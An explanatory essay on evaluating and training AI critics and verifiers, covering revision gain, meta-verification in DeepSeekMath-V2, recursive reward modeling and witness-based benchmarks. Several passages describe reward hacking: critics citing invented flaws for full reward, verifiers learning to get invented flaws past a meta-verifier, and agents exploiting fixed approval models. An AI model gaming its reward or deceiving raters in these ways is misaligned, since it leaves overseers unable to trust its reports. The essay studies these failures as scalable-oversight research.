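RealCritic has no condition in which a model revises a solution without first writing a critique. Revision gain requires one. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it is

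revision gain = share correct after revising with the critique − share correct after revising without it

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong. Without a critique, a reviser corrects 30% of the wrong answers and leaves the right ones alone. With a critique, it corrects 45% of the wrong answers but makes 5% of the right ones wrong.

- Without the critique, accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, because 30% of 30 is 9.
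- With the critique, the reviser repairs 13.5 points' worth of answers (45% of 30) and spoils 3.5 (5% of 70), so accuracy rises to 80%.

The revision gain is one point. Comparing only the revised answers with the originals would show an improvement of ten points, but the reviser could have achieved nine of those without a critique.

The result also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. If w is the share of wrong answers,

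revision gain = w × (increase in repair rate) − (1 − w) × (increase in spoiling rate)

With the rates in the example, the critic leaves accuracy unchanged when a quarter of the answers are wrong. If only 20% are wrong, it lowers accuracy by one point. On a test set like RealCritic's, where half the solutions are wrong, the same critic would raise accuracy by five points. A benchmark with many wrong answers therefore favours aggressive critics, which may lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right.

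A long text is rarely just right or wrong, but researchers can measure the damage a revision does to it in a similar way. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) scores revised research reports against a list of criteria. Its "break rate" is the share of criteria that the original report at least partly covered and the revised report scores lower on.

As in the 2022 experiment, revising once without a critique may be too weak a comparison if writing the critique takes extra computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gave small models the same number of tokens (pieces of text) for each method. No method was significantly better than sampling more answers, and six were significantly worse. All six ask the model to judge or rewrite its own work. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that an explicit self-critique step improved revision in most settings, for example from 44.9% to 47.2% on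 a set of olympiad problems with one 7-billion-parameter model. The two results are compatible, because a critique can improve a revision and still help less than using the same computation to sample more answers.

### Revisers that start again and critics that give the answer

A reviser can also ignore the critique and solve the problem from scratch. If its answer is right, the critique is wrongly credited. To detect this, Tang and colleagues wrote a check in which a second model looks for responses that solve the problem before criticising the solution, or that name an error and then work around it. Experts read 100 responses and found that 98 followed the required format, so the researchers left the check out of the scoring.

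That check only covers the visible response. A model like o1-mini produces hidden reasoning first, so it could solve the problem there, compare its answer with the solution, and then write what looks like a step-by-step critique. This might partly explain why it did best.

A stronger test is to change the critique and keep everything else the same. Kim and colleagues, who trained critics for writing tasks (a different group from the one that recruited the 45 scientists), did this in the test with mismatched critiques described earlier. They also tried giving the reviser the same general advice for every answer, covering qualities such as clarity and relevance. This raised scores by 1.01 points, about as much as revising with no critique and far less than critiques written for the answers being revised. So the reviser was using the comments specific to each answer.

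The opposite problem arises when the critic simply states the correct answer and the reviser copies it. Revision gain then measures how well the critic solves the problem. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) deals with this by scanning feedback and masking any passage that reveals the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) uses a penalty in a related setting, where one model rewrites a question to make it easier for another to solve. The reward is

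reward = 1 if the final answer is correct − λ if the rewritten question gives the answer away

where λ sets the size of the penalty. To detect a giveaway, a judge model measures how surprising it finds the correct answer after reading the original question and after reading the rewritten one. The penalty applies if the surprise falls by more than a set factor.

It would be hard to apply this penalty to critiques, because a good critique should make the correct answer more predictable. For the median function described earlier, the most useful thing a critic can say is that lists of even length need the average of the two middle numbers, which is almost the repair itself. This is fine for someone who just wants a working function, but it is more of a problem when people use critiques to supervise a model, because an answer without reasons gives them nothing to check. One could measure how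 much the reasons matter by giving the reviser only the critic's proposed answer and seeing whether the revisions are just as good.

### The same critique with different revisers

Kim and colleagues varied the size of the critic and the reviser separately (see the first section). They used 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing assignments. A model judge rated each critique and how closely the reviser followed it. The table gives the differences on a 10-point scale.

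| Change | Quality of the critique | How closely the reviser followed it | Improvement from first draft to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic, same reviser (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser, same critique (4 comparisons) | same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

On average, using a larger reviser added about four times as much improvement as using a larger critic. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness doesn't depend on the critique alone.

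One of their cases shows how this can happen. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and conflict. A small critic's suggestions were separate additions, such as a former rival, and the reviser made most of them. A larger critic's suggestion was a redesign that coordinated the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the reviser adopted only scattered pieces of it, and its revision was rated lower for following the critique (3.50 against 8.75). The researchers chose this case because it fits the pattern, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

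The table is weaker evidence about critics than it first appears. The judge rated the larger critics' critiques only slightly better, so their revisions should be only slightly better too. The two Llama comparisons had the largest increases in critique quality and also the largest improvements from using a larger critic, so a much better critic might help a great deal.

The last column measures improvement over the first draft, which also isn't a revision gain, because a larger model would probably write a better second draft without any critique. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes the missing comparison between revisions made with and without feedback. In its more natural set of examples, a large reviser resolved the issue described in the feedback in 70% of cases without seeing the feedback and 89% when it saw it. A small reviser resolved the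 issue in 26% and 53% of cases, respectively.

By this measure, the small reviser benefited more, gaining 27 points against the large reviser's 19. But the large reviser had less room to improve, and feedback led it to resolve a larger share of the issues it would otherwise have left, 63% (19 of 30) compared with 36% (27 of 74) for the small one.

Neither reviser resolved every issue that the feedback named. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found a similar resistance to feedback and ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning, but did not find the cause.

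If usefulness depends on the reviser, a critic should do best with the reviser it trained with. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each with a different reviser, and used their critiques to train one 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained with that model raised the model's score by 3.63 points, while the critics trained with two smaller models raised it by 2.75 and 2.29. All three critics helped, which means much of what a critic learns carries over to other revisers. But a leaderboard's ranking of critics may still depend on which reviser it uses.

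### Rewarding critics for better revisions

Several groups have trained critics by rewarding them for the revisions their critiques produce. Their results help show how well this measure works, because training tends to expose whatever a reward leaves out.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, introduced a method called RCO. For each critique, a reviser writes five new versions of the answer. A model judge compares each version with the original twice, swapping their order the second time. A version earns 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The average, called critique utility, is the critique's reward.

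They tested it on dialogue, summarising, question answering, mathematics and code, with GPT-4 as the judge. They also had revisers work without a critique, so readers can calculate the revision gain.

| Source of the critique | Preference for the revision over the original | Gain over no critique |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 72.6% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, untrained as a critic | 75.8% | 3.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained to write critiques that a judge prefers | 72.9% | 0.3 |
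| LLaMA-3-70B, untrained as a critic | 82.2% | 9.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained with RCO | 84.3% | 11.7 |

A critique utility of 73% is no better than what a reviser reaches without a critique. The third row shows that training a critic to score well with a judge didn't make its critiques useful for revision. Yu and colleagues write that these critiques were often thorough but vague about what to change.

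Leaving out the no-critique score matters for reporting results but much less for training. RCO compares critiques of the same answer, and subtracting the same number from all their rewards wouldn't change how they rank.

People's opinions of critiques and revisions also diverged. In 200 comparisons, people preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of LLaMA-3-70B by 50.5 percentage points, but preferred the resulting revisions by only 19.5. Each of these margins has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the 31-point difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The RCO critic's margin over the critic trained to please a judge was 8.5 points for critiques and 20.5 for revisions. This 12-point difference is in the opposite direction, but could be noise.

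### Knowing that an answer is wrong and knowing how to fix it

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding critics only for the revisions they lead to makes them lopsided. They trained critics for mathematics problems while keeping the reviser fixed, and tried three rewards. The first was 1 if the revised answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and the second subtracted the original answer's score from the revised answer's. These first two rewards made the critic too cautious, so the reviser changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones but corrected hardly any more of the wrong ones.

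The third reward was meant to encourage repairs. It gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and nothing if the revised answer was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive. It led to more repairs but didn't reduce the spoiling much, probably because the critic loses only 0.2 when it spoils a right answer, so it can spoil five for every one it repairs without lowering its total reward.

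Xi and colleagues attribute both failures to the critic's verdicts. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. They therefore separate discriminability (telling right answers from wrong ones) from helpfulness (giving advice that leads to a corrected answer). Helpfulness in this sense is not rated by people. Their method first rewards only correct verdicts. In a second stage, it rewards correct revisions and keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts.

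With a 3-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, 36.9% of first answers were correct. After revision, 44.2% were correct with a critic that had only imitated example critiques, and 48.6% with the two-stage critic. The imitation-only critic's verdicts were right 66.5% of the time, and the two-stage critic's 82.8%. Revision without a critique was not tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the first answers came from the critiques.

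The researchers measured advice separately from verdicts by using the answer key to decide which answers needed revising. This raised the result on MATH to 48.4% for the imitating critic and 53.3% for the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic's lead was about as large as before, so it gave better advice as well as better verdicts.

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the first answers were 50.0% correct. The imitating critic lowered this to 46.5%, but its critiques raised it to 56.3% when the answer key was used to keep correct answers from being changed. This suggests that the critic gave useful advice and did harm only because it couldn't tell which answers needed it.

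Even that may be too generous, because AQuA questions have only five options. A reviser that changed only its wrong answers, guessing among the other four options, would correct a quarter of them and reach 62.5% accuracy. The imitating critic fell short of this, and the two-stage critic only slightly exceeded it, at 65.4%. The comparison isn't exact, since the revisers may not have been able to tell which answers were wrong, but it shows that improvement on multiple-choice questions can be weak evidence of good advice.

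Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, applied the same distinction to web pages, which a program can test by clicking through them in a browser. A page has about a dozen requirements, and the critic reads the code and says which of the explicitly stated ones it fails. The score for verdicts is

share of failed requirements it rejects + share of satisfied requirements it accepts − 1

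so a critic that rejects everything scores zero. The score for advice is the average improvement in the page's test results over several revisions. Critics trained on only one of the two scores did worse than a critic trained on verdicts first and then on both. Which single score was better depended on the benchmark.

Meng and colleagues also trained a model to write and revise pages without a critic. On WebGen-Bench, its revised pages scored 26.7%, compared with 38.9% for the model trained with a critic. Most of this 12-point gap was already present in the first drafts, which scored 22.6% and 34.2%. Revision added 4.1 points without a critique and 4.7 with one. On WebRise, the other benchmark, revision added 4.4 points without a critique and 2.4 with one. Better drafts are harder to improve, so the critic may have helped revision more than these gains suggest. But training with a critic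 seems to have helped mainly by making the model write better first drafts.

Their individual cases show how little a single revision reveals about the critique behind it. Two critiques of a petition page gave the same verdicts, including the correct verdict that signing was broken. Only one identified the cause, that the page treated opening the petition as having signed it, and only that critique led to a working page. For another page, the critic correctly asked for a missing piece of code, but the reviser added it in one attempt and left it out in another, so a test based on a single revision could have scored the same critique as a success or a failure.

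Averaging over many revisions would deal with the reviser's inconsistency, but it wouldn't expose every bad critique. On a page for sharing chat messages, the critic wrongly claimed that selecting a message didn't work. The reviser changed a hidden checkbox that had no effect on the selection, and the page passed the same checks as before, so the critic received no penalty for the false claim.

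## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to check the checker

No answer key or test program can judge a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to judge proofs directly. They also trained a second model to judge the verifier's critiques. The verifier's main purpose was to supply the reward for training another model, the generator, to write proofs.

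### The right score for invented reasons

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique, and gives a score as its verdict. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0. For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. The verifier's first reward was

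reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the response contains a critique and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This reward doesn't depend on the content of the critique. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but cites a division by zero that isn't in the proof, receives the full reward. A verifier that detects that a proof is flawed without identifying the flaw can guess either of the two lower scores and receive a reward of at least 0.5.

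Wang and colleagues found that models could choose correctly between two answers while giving flawed critiques. On mathematics problems with definite answers, the models they tested rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, which the researchers attribute to the large number of possible answers. A score with only three levels gives little protection against a model reaching the correct score through a flawed critique.

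### Checking whether the flaws exist

Shao and colleagues call their remedy meta-verification. It asks whether the flaws named in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques, and a model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings through the same kind of reward. The ratings follow these rules:

- 0 if all the flaws that the critique names are unfounded.
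- 0.5 if only some are unfounded, or if all are genuine but the score doesn't follow from them or the wording is inaccurate.
- 1 otherwise.

The meta-verifier doesn't have to solve the problem or grade the proof. Its instructions say to accept a critique that names no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. Its rating is therefore a rough measure of precision, and only the score reward penalises a verifier for missing a flaw. The researchers multiplied the two:

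reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

The table applies both rewards to a proof that an expert scored 0.5, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Critique | Verifier's score | First reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the real flaw and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
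| Names no flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The combined reward closes the loophole, but it can also discourage the verifier from reporting minor errors. If the verifier detects signs of a minor error but its best guess at what the error is has less than a 50% chance of being right, it earns more on average by accepting the proof than by reporting the guess. This doesn't apply to fatal errors, because accepting a proof that contains one earns nothing. The reward also doesn't measure completeness, so a verifier that finds only one of three genuine flaws earns full marks if that flaw justifies the correct score.

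Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification on the generator. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the generator's reward on the proof and 24% on its critique of the proof, which they scored like the verifier's critiques. If the proof scored 0, the generator could still get a reward of 0.24 by accurately explaining what was wrong, but it would get nothing for claiming the proof was correct.

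### From 0.85 to 0.96

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores it gave the proofs were as accurate as before. Taken at face value, the higher rating means the verifier gave better reasons for its scores.

However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. They would rise if the verifier invented fewer flaws, but also if it learned to describe invented flaws in ways the meta-verifier accepts. Testing on held-out proofs shows that the ratings also improve on new proofs, but not that they are accurate. Experts had already rated critiques to train the meta-verifier, so the researchers could have asked them to rate critiques from before and after the change without telling them which were which. The paper reports neither this comparison nor how often the meta-verifier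 agrees with experts.

The average is also hard to interpret because it includes critiques that name no flaws, which normally get a rating of 1. If half the critiques named no flaws, the average for the rest would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. Some of that rise could come from shorter lists of flaws. A verifier can raise a critique's rating from 0.5 to 1 by leaving out a doubtful second complaint, but it will sometimes leave out a real flaw.

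Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a critique would match a human one, and used its predictions as part of the reward for a critic. When they left this model unchanged, it became less accurate as the critic's writing changed during training, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it with new comparisons to human critiques. The DeepSeek meta-verifier learned from critiques written before its ratings became part of the reward, so it may likewise be less reliable on critiques written afterward.

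Experts graded the finished system's proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 attempts to verify it. This is only weak evidence that the verifier seldom invents flaws in correct proofs, because the system kept searching for a proof that would pass all 64 and may have passed over other correct proofs that drew false complaints.

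### Replacing the human labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to score its proofs. The researchers first gave the experts several of the verifier's critiques as an aid, then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that names a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
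3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If none of the critiques names a valid flaw, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Repeated checking helps catch flaws that the verifier finds only some of the time. If it finds a flaw in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of finding it at least once in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. But repetition also produces more false alarms. A verifier that reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of its critiques of a correct proof has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 64. The meta-verifier has to filter these out, which may be hard when the same false alarm keeps recurring. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), checkers based on GPT-5.4 kept citing nonexistent gaps in valid proofs, however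 often the researchers repeated the test.

This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, but it still depended on experts' earlier scores for the first proofs and their ratings of critiques. People also checked the automatic labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no figure.

The procedure fails when the verifier never notices a flaw in a proof. No critique mentions the flaw, so the meta-verifier has nothing to check. The proof gets a score of 1, and the verifier then learns to accept similar proofs.

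A later system shows that such flaws occur. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA built on DeepSeek's method. Their system accepted a proof only if two differently trained versions of a model gave it full marks in all 16 of their judgements. The researchers tested this rule on 300 proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies as the standard. The rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. A third version of the model also gave this proof full marks in all eight of its judgements.

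The jury can also overrate solutions. At the 2026 IMO, both the system's verifier and the jury estimated its total at about 32 out of 42 points, while the official graders gave it 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The whole difference came from two problems on which the models gave too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot shared by model-based verifiers. They had also dropped DeepSeek's reward for self-critique. Their result shows that a system can reach gold without that reward, but they didn't compare training with and without it.

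Formal proofs can provide labels that depend less on a model's opinion. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on step-by-step labels grounded in Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The reward uses the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. If a proof contains both kinds of step, giving every step the same label makes this product zero. But Lean can only check the formal version of a proof, so a model still has to confirm that this version matches the ordinary-language proof.

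### Matching a critique to an expert's notes

A meta-verifier has an easier task if an expert has already found the errors. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems. Experts marked the first fatal error in each flawed proof, along with any smaller, repairable errors before it. The experts could see analyses by models while they worked, but were told not to trust them by default.

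One proof tries to show that, of all closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. The last step concludes this because the circle is the only candidate the calculation leaves, without proving that a shortest curve exists. The expert marked this as a fatal error. An earlier step also has a minor sign convention mistake. A critic that rejected the proof only because of the sign mistake would reach the right verdict and make a true complaint, but it would miss the fatal error.

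The meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with the expert's notes and is told not to grade the proof again. A point matches only if it concerns the same step and gives essentially the same reason. A critique of a flawed proof gets one of four scores:

- 1 for finding all the relevant errors and making no significant false claims.
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones or adding minor false claims.
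- 0.5 for rejecting the proof without identifying the fatal error.
- 0 for accepting the proof.

The meta-verifier's assessments matched those of experts 96.7% of the time. But when gpt-oss-120b judged the proofs without an expert's notes, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. Wang and colleagues' small test showed a similar advantage from having a human critique for comparison.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score on invalid proofs when reasons count |
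|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 kept about 75% of the credit for its correct rejections. This could mean that half its critiques missed the fatal error and the rest were perfect, or that nearly all of them found it but were incomplete. Claude rejected far fewer invalid proofs but kept 92% of the credit, so its reasons for rejecting them were usually good.

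In the researchers' error analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a serious error.

Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this method measures whether the critique missed an important error. But it needs an expert's notes on every proof, and it counts a real flaw as a false claim if the flaw comes before the fatal error and the expert overlooked it. It also penalizes invented flaws less. A critic that rejects a flawed proof based only on invented flaws still gets 0.5, while DeepSeek's combined reward would be zero.

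Kong and colleagues used the same scores as a reward and compared the result with training on verdicts alone. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the share of invalid proofs rejected rose from 67.3% to 72.1%, and the share of valid proofs accepted rose from 65.5% to 66.1%. Rewarding better reasons may improve verdicts too, though the differences could be noise with so few proofs.

### Boxes instead of explanations

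For some tasks, a simple rule can replace the meta-verifier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, trained critics to judge whether an image matches a written description. Some critics explained an error in words, and a small language model judged whether the explanation meant the same as a reference. Others drew a box around the error, and the reward was its overlap with a reference box:

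overlap = area shared by the two boxes / total area that they cover

Training with boxes and training with text produced about equally accurate verdicts, although the paper summarizes this finding by saying that boxes "beat" text. With one starting model, accuracy was 66.1% after training with boxes and 66.2% with text. With the other, it was 67.1% and 67.0%. Each training step took about a fifth less time with boxes. Training with boxes also uses no judge model, so the critic can't learn to exploit a judge's errors, although the experiment didn't measure whether the critics trained on text had done so.

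Zhang and colleagues also found that separating the rewards for verdicts and boxes raised accuracy by 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points compared with multiplying them. With a multiplied reward, a critic learns nothing about locating an error until it gets the verdict right. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got better verdicts when they rewarded a critique only if its verdict was correct. Neither effect was large, and the tasks differ, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek was right to multiply its rewards.

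A box is easy to check partly because it contains less information than an explanation. A critic could draw a box around the correct object and still be wrong about the problem with it. The quoted excerpts in FLAWS have the same limitation.

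## Who can rate a critique when nobody can check the answer

DeepSeek could train its meta-verifier because experts had rated a sample of critiques. A box around an error in an image is easy to check because anyone can see the image. Neither method works once an answer is too long or too advanced for any expert to judge. Someone who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge a critique of it either, and if they ask for a critique of the critique, somebody has to judge that too.

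### Judging the help instead of the work

Recursive reward modeling is an attempt to turn this regress into a method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people first train a model on tasks they can judge unaided. That model then helps them judge a second model's work on harder tasks, and the second model helps them with even harder ones. To train a model to write a fantasy novel, for example, people would use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, and a critic can also be a helper of this kind.

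Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the one it helps people judge. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, and they compare this to a known type of problem in computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take extremely long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. With a critic, the task resembles establishing a statement of the form

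∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which here means that there is an answer x that holds up against every critique y. Nobody has to go through every critique. One model proposes x, the critic proposes the most damaging y it can find, and a person judges only that pair.

This works only if the critic finds a damaging critique when one exists and the person can judge it correctly. In the test on competition programming problems, an early version of CriticGPT couldn't find the bugs, and its critiques made no significant difference to people's choices.

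Leike and colleagues assume that answers are easier to judge than to produce, except when the answer is only yes or no. They expect judging to become easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. A critic's verdict is a yes/no answer, so on its own it gives a person very little help. The method therefore depends on the critic's reasons being easier to check than the original answer.

They also leave open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next model, or whether training can be set up to reduce them.

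### Which critiques are easy to check

Some critiques come with a test that anyone can run. Running the median function from the first section on 1, 2, 3, 10 exposes its error. A counterexample can also refute a mathematical claim, however long the supposed proof is.

A critique's claim that something is missing is harder to check. To confirm that a long report never mentions a known source of bias, a reader has to search all of it. Someone who knows the text can easily refute a false claim of omission. One scientist did this by replying to a machine review with the line numbers of the correction it had called missing. If something is missing, the reader still has to decide whether the report should have included it.

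A flaw can also be spread over a long argument. Suppose a forecast multiplies twenty estimates, each 3.5% too high. Each estimate is defensible, but their product is almost double what it should be. A critic can point this out in one sentence, but a reader has to re-examine all twenty estimates to confirm it.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, where nobody can run a test or look up the right answer. They argue that people can judge a critique more easily than they can settle the question. For example, people who disagree about a philosophical theory often agree on which objections to it are important. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central the disputed point is, how successfully the critique attacks it and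 whether its claims are correct. Rating even a short argument and critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

One of the arguments is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake because the premise is only about what she believes. A better critique objects to the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

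So people can sometimes agree closely about a critique even without an answer key, but it is less clear how often they do. Most of the raters were the researchers themselves, at least 444 of the 951 critiques have only one rater, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity remains. The raters could also fully understand each argument, which wouldn't be possible with an answer beyond their abilities.

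### The symmetry problem

Suppose a rater can't follow a model's proof, and a critic objects that step 40 assumes what the proof is meant to show. The objection sounds plausible, but a rater who can't check step 40 can't tell whether the proof is wrong or the critique is misleading.

Planting flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did, can test how well a critic finds them, but it doesn't help a rater decide whether a particular complaint about an unaltered answer is true. The rater may then judge the critique by how it sounds, as GPT-5.4 may have done when it rated paper reviews.

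### Why better answers make ratings less trustworthy

A rater who is usually right about critiques can still accept mostly invalid ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 critiques when a rater accepts 90% of valid critiques and 30% of invalid ones.

| Valid critiques | Valid ones accepted | Invalid ones accepted | Share of accepted critiques that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 150 | 75% |
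| 100 | 90 | 270 | 25% |

The rater is equally skilled in both rows, accepting 90% of valid critiques and 30% of invalid ones. Acceptance therefore triples the odds that a critique is valid. Even odds become 3 to 1, or 75%, but if only a tenth of critiques are valid, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3, or 25%. To get back to 75% in that case, the rater would have to accept only about 3% of invalid critiques while still accepting 90% of valid ones.

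As models improve, their answers contain fewer flaws, so a critic that must always write something will more often make invalid points. Allowing it to stay silent only delays the problem. Suppose a critic raises a valid point about 80% of flawed answers and an invalid one about 10% of sound answers. If half the answers are flawed, 89% of its critiques are valid. If 2% are flawed, that share falls to 14%. The remaining flaws are also likely to be subtler, so the rater may recognise fewer of the valid critiques.

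Reviews of scientific papers are still far from this. In the study with 45 scientists, experts judged about 89% of the points correct. If that share is accurate, 96% of the points accepted by the rater in the example would be correct.

Training a critic on such ratings makes the problem worse, because it rewards the critic for accepted critiques whether or not they are valid. The 30% is an average, and raters probably accept some kinds of invalid critique, such as complaints about steps they can't check, far more often than others. A critic can earn more reward by writing more of those. Suppose training doubles the acceptance rate for invalid critiques to 60%, while a tenth of all critiques are still valid. The rater now accepts 63% of critiques, up from 36%, so the critic seems to have improved, but the share of accepted critiques that are valid has fallen from 25% to 14%.

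Leike and colleagues show a similar effect in an Atari game. An agent trained against a fixed model of human approval kept earning more approval while its actual game score collapsed. They recommend that people keep giving feedback during training to spot and correct such exploits. This helps when people can recognise an exploit, but a rater who can't tell that a critique is invalid will approve it again.

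### Requiring evidence that a weaker judge can check

One way to break the symmetry is to ignore any critique that doesn't come with checkable evidence. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, use this idea to compare models on problems that people may be unable to write, solve or grade. They rely on five definitions:

- A witness is evidence of an error that one can check by reading only a short part of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction.
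- A subject is witness-admitting if its wrong answers have witnesses.
- A verifier is a person or model that spends a limited amount of effort on a witness and then upholds it, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. It must be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness.
- A critique is a claim together with a witness.
- An answer is critique-resilient if a given set of critics can't produce a critique that the verifier upholds against it.

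For the median function, the list 1, 2, 3, 10 is a witness. The invented flaw, that the function crashes on a list with one element, has no witness, since the function returns that element. A sound verifier accepts no invalid critiques, so every critique it accepts is valid, however rare valid ones are. Even if a verifier accepted 1% of invalid critiques, 91% of the critiques it accepted would be valid, assuming it accepted the same 90% of valid critiques and a tenth of all critiques were valid.

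This guarantee applies only when the verifier upholds a witness, which shows that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces such a witness, the answer may be right, or the critics may have missed the error.

The test has four steps:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. The researchers drop the question if another model shows that the question is badly posed or the answer is faulty.
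2. A second model answers the question, and the first either accepts the answer or criticises it.
3. The two models can debate the critique for up to five turns each.
4. Models that weren't involved vote on the critique. If they don't all agree, a person decides.

A critique can also claim that an answer is too obscure to check with reasonable effort. Allowing this claim pushes the answering model towards answers that others can check, which may help with long or vague arguments. But deciding whether a gap in an argument is too large is a matter of judgement, and GPT-5.5 was often too strict with university-level proofs.

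Marro and colleagues tested eight models on 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. They modelled the chance that an answer survives as

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

and estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the results. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions.

That is weaker support than it seems, because four of the models were far stronger than the other four. A method that separated the two groups correctly but ordered the models at random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76.

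The experiment also hardly tested whether the judges could recognise invalid critiques. In the main comparison, the panels of models upheld 566 critiques, rejected 10 and passed 44 to people. If the panels were right, almost all the critiques were valid, and a judge that upheld everything would have done nearly as well.

The same problem affects the evidence that weak models can judge critiques. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet its verdicts on critiques agreed with those of the much stronger GPT-5.4 in 95.3% of cases. Its F1 score was 97.6%, the same as it would be if every agreement were on the more common verdict (2 × 0.953 / (1 + 0.953)). The two models therefore almost never agreed on the rarer verdict, and their high overall agreement is weak evidence that GPT-3.5 could recognise it.

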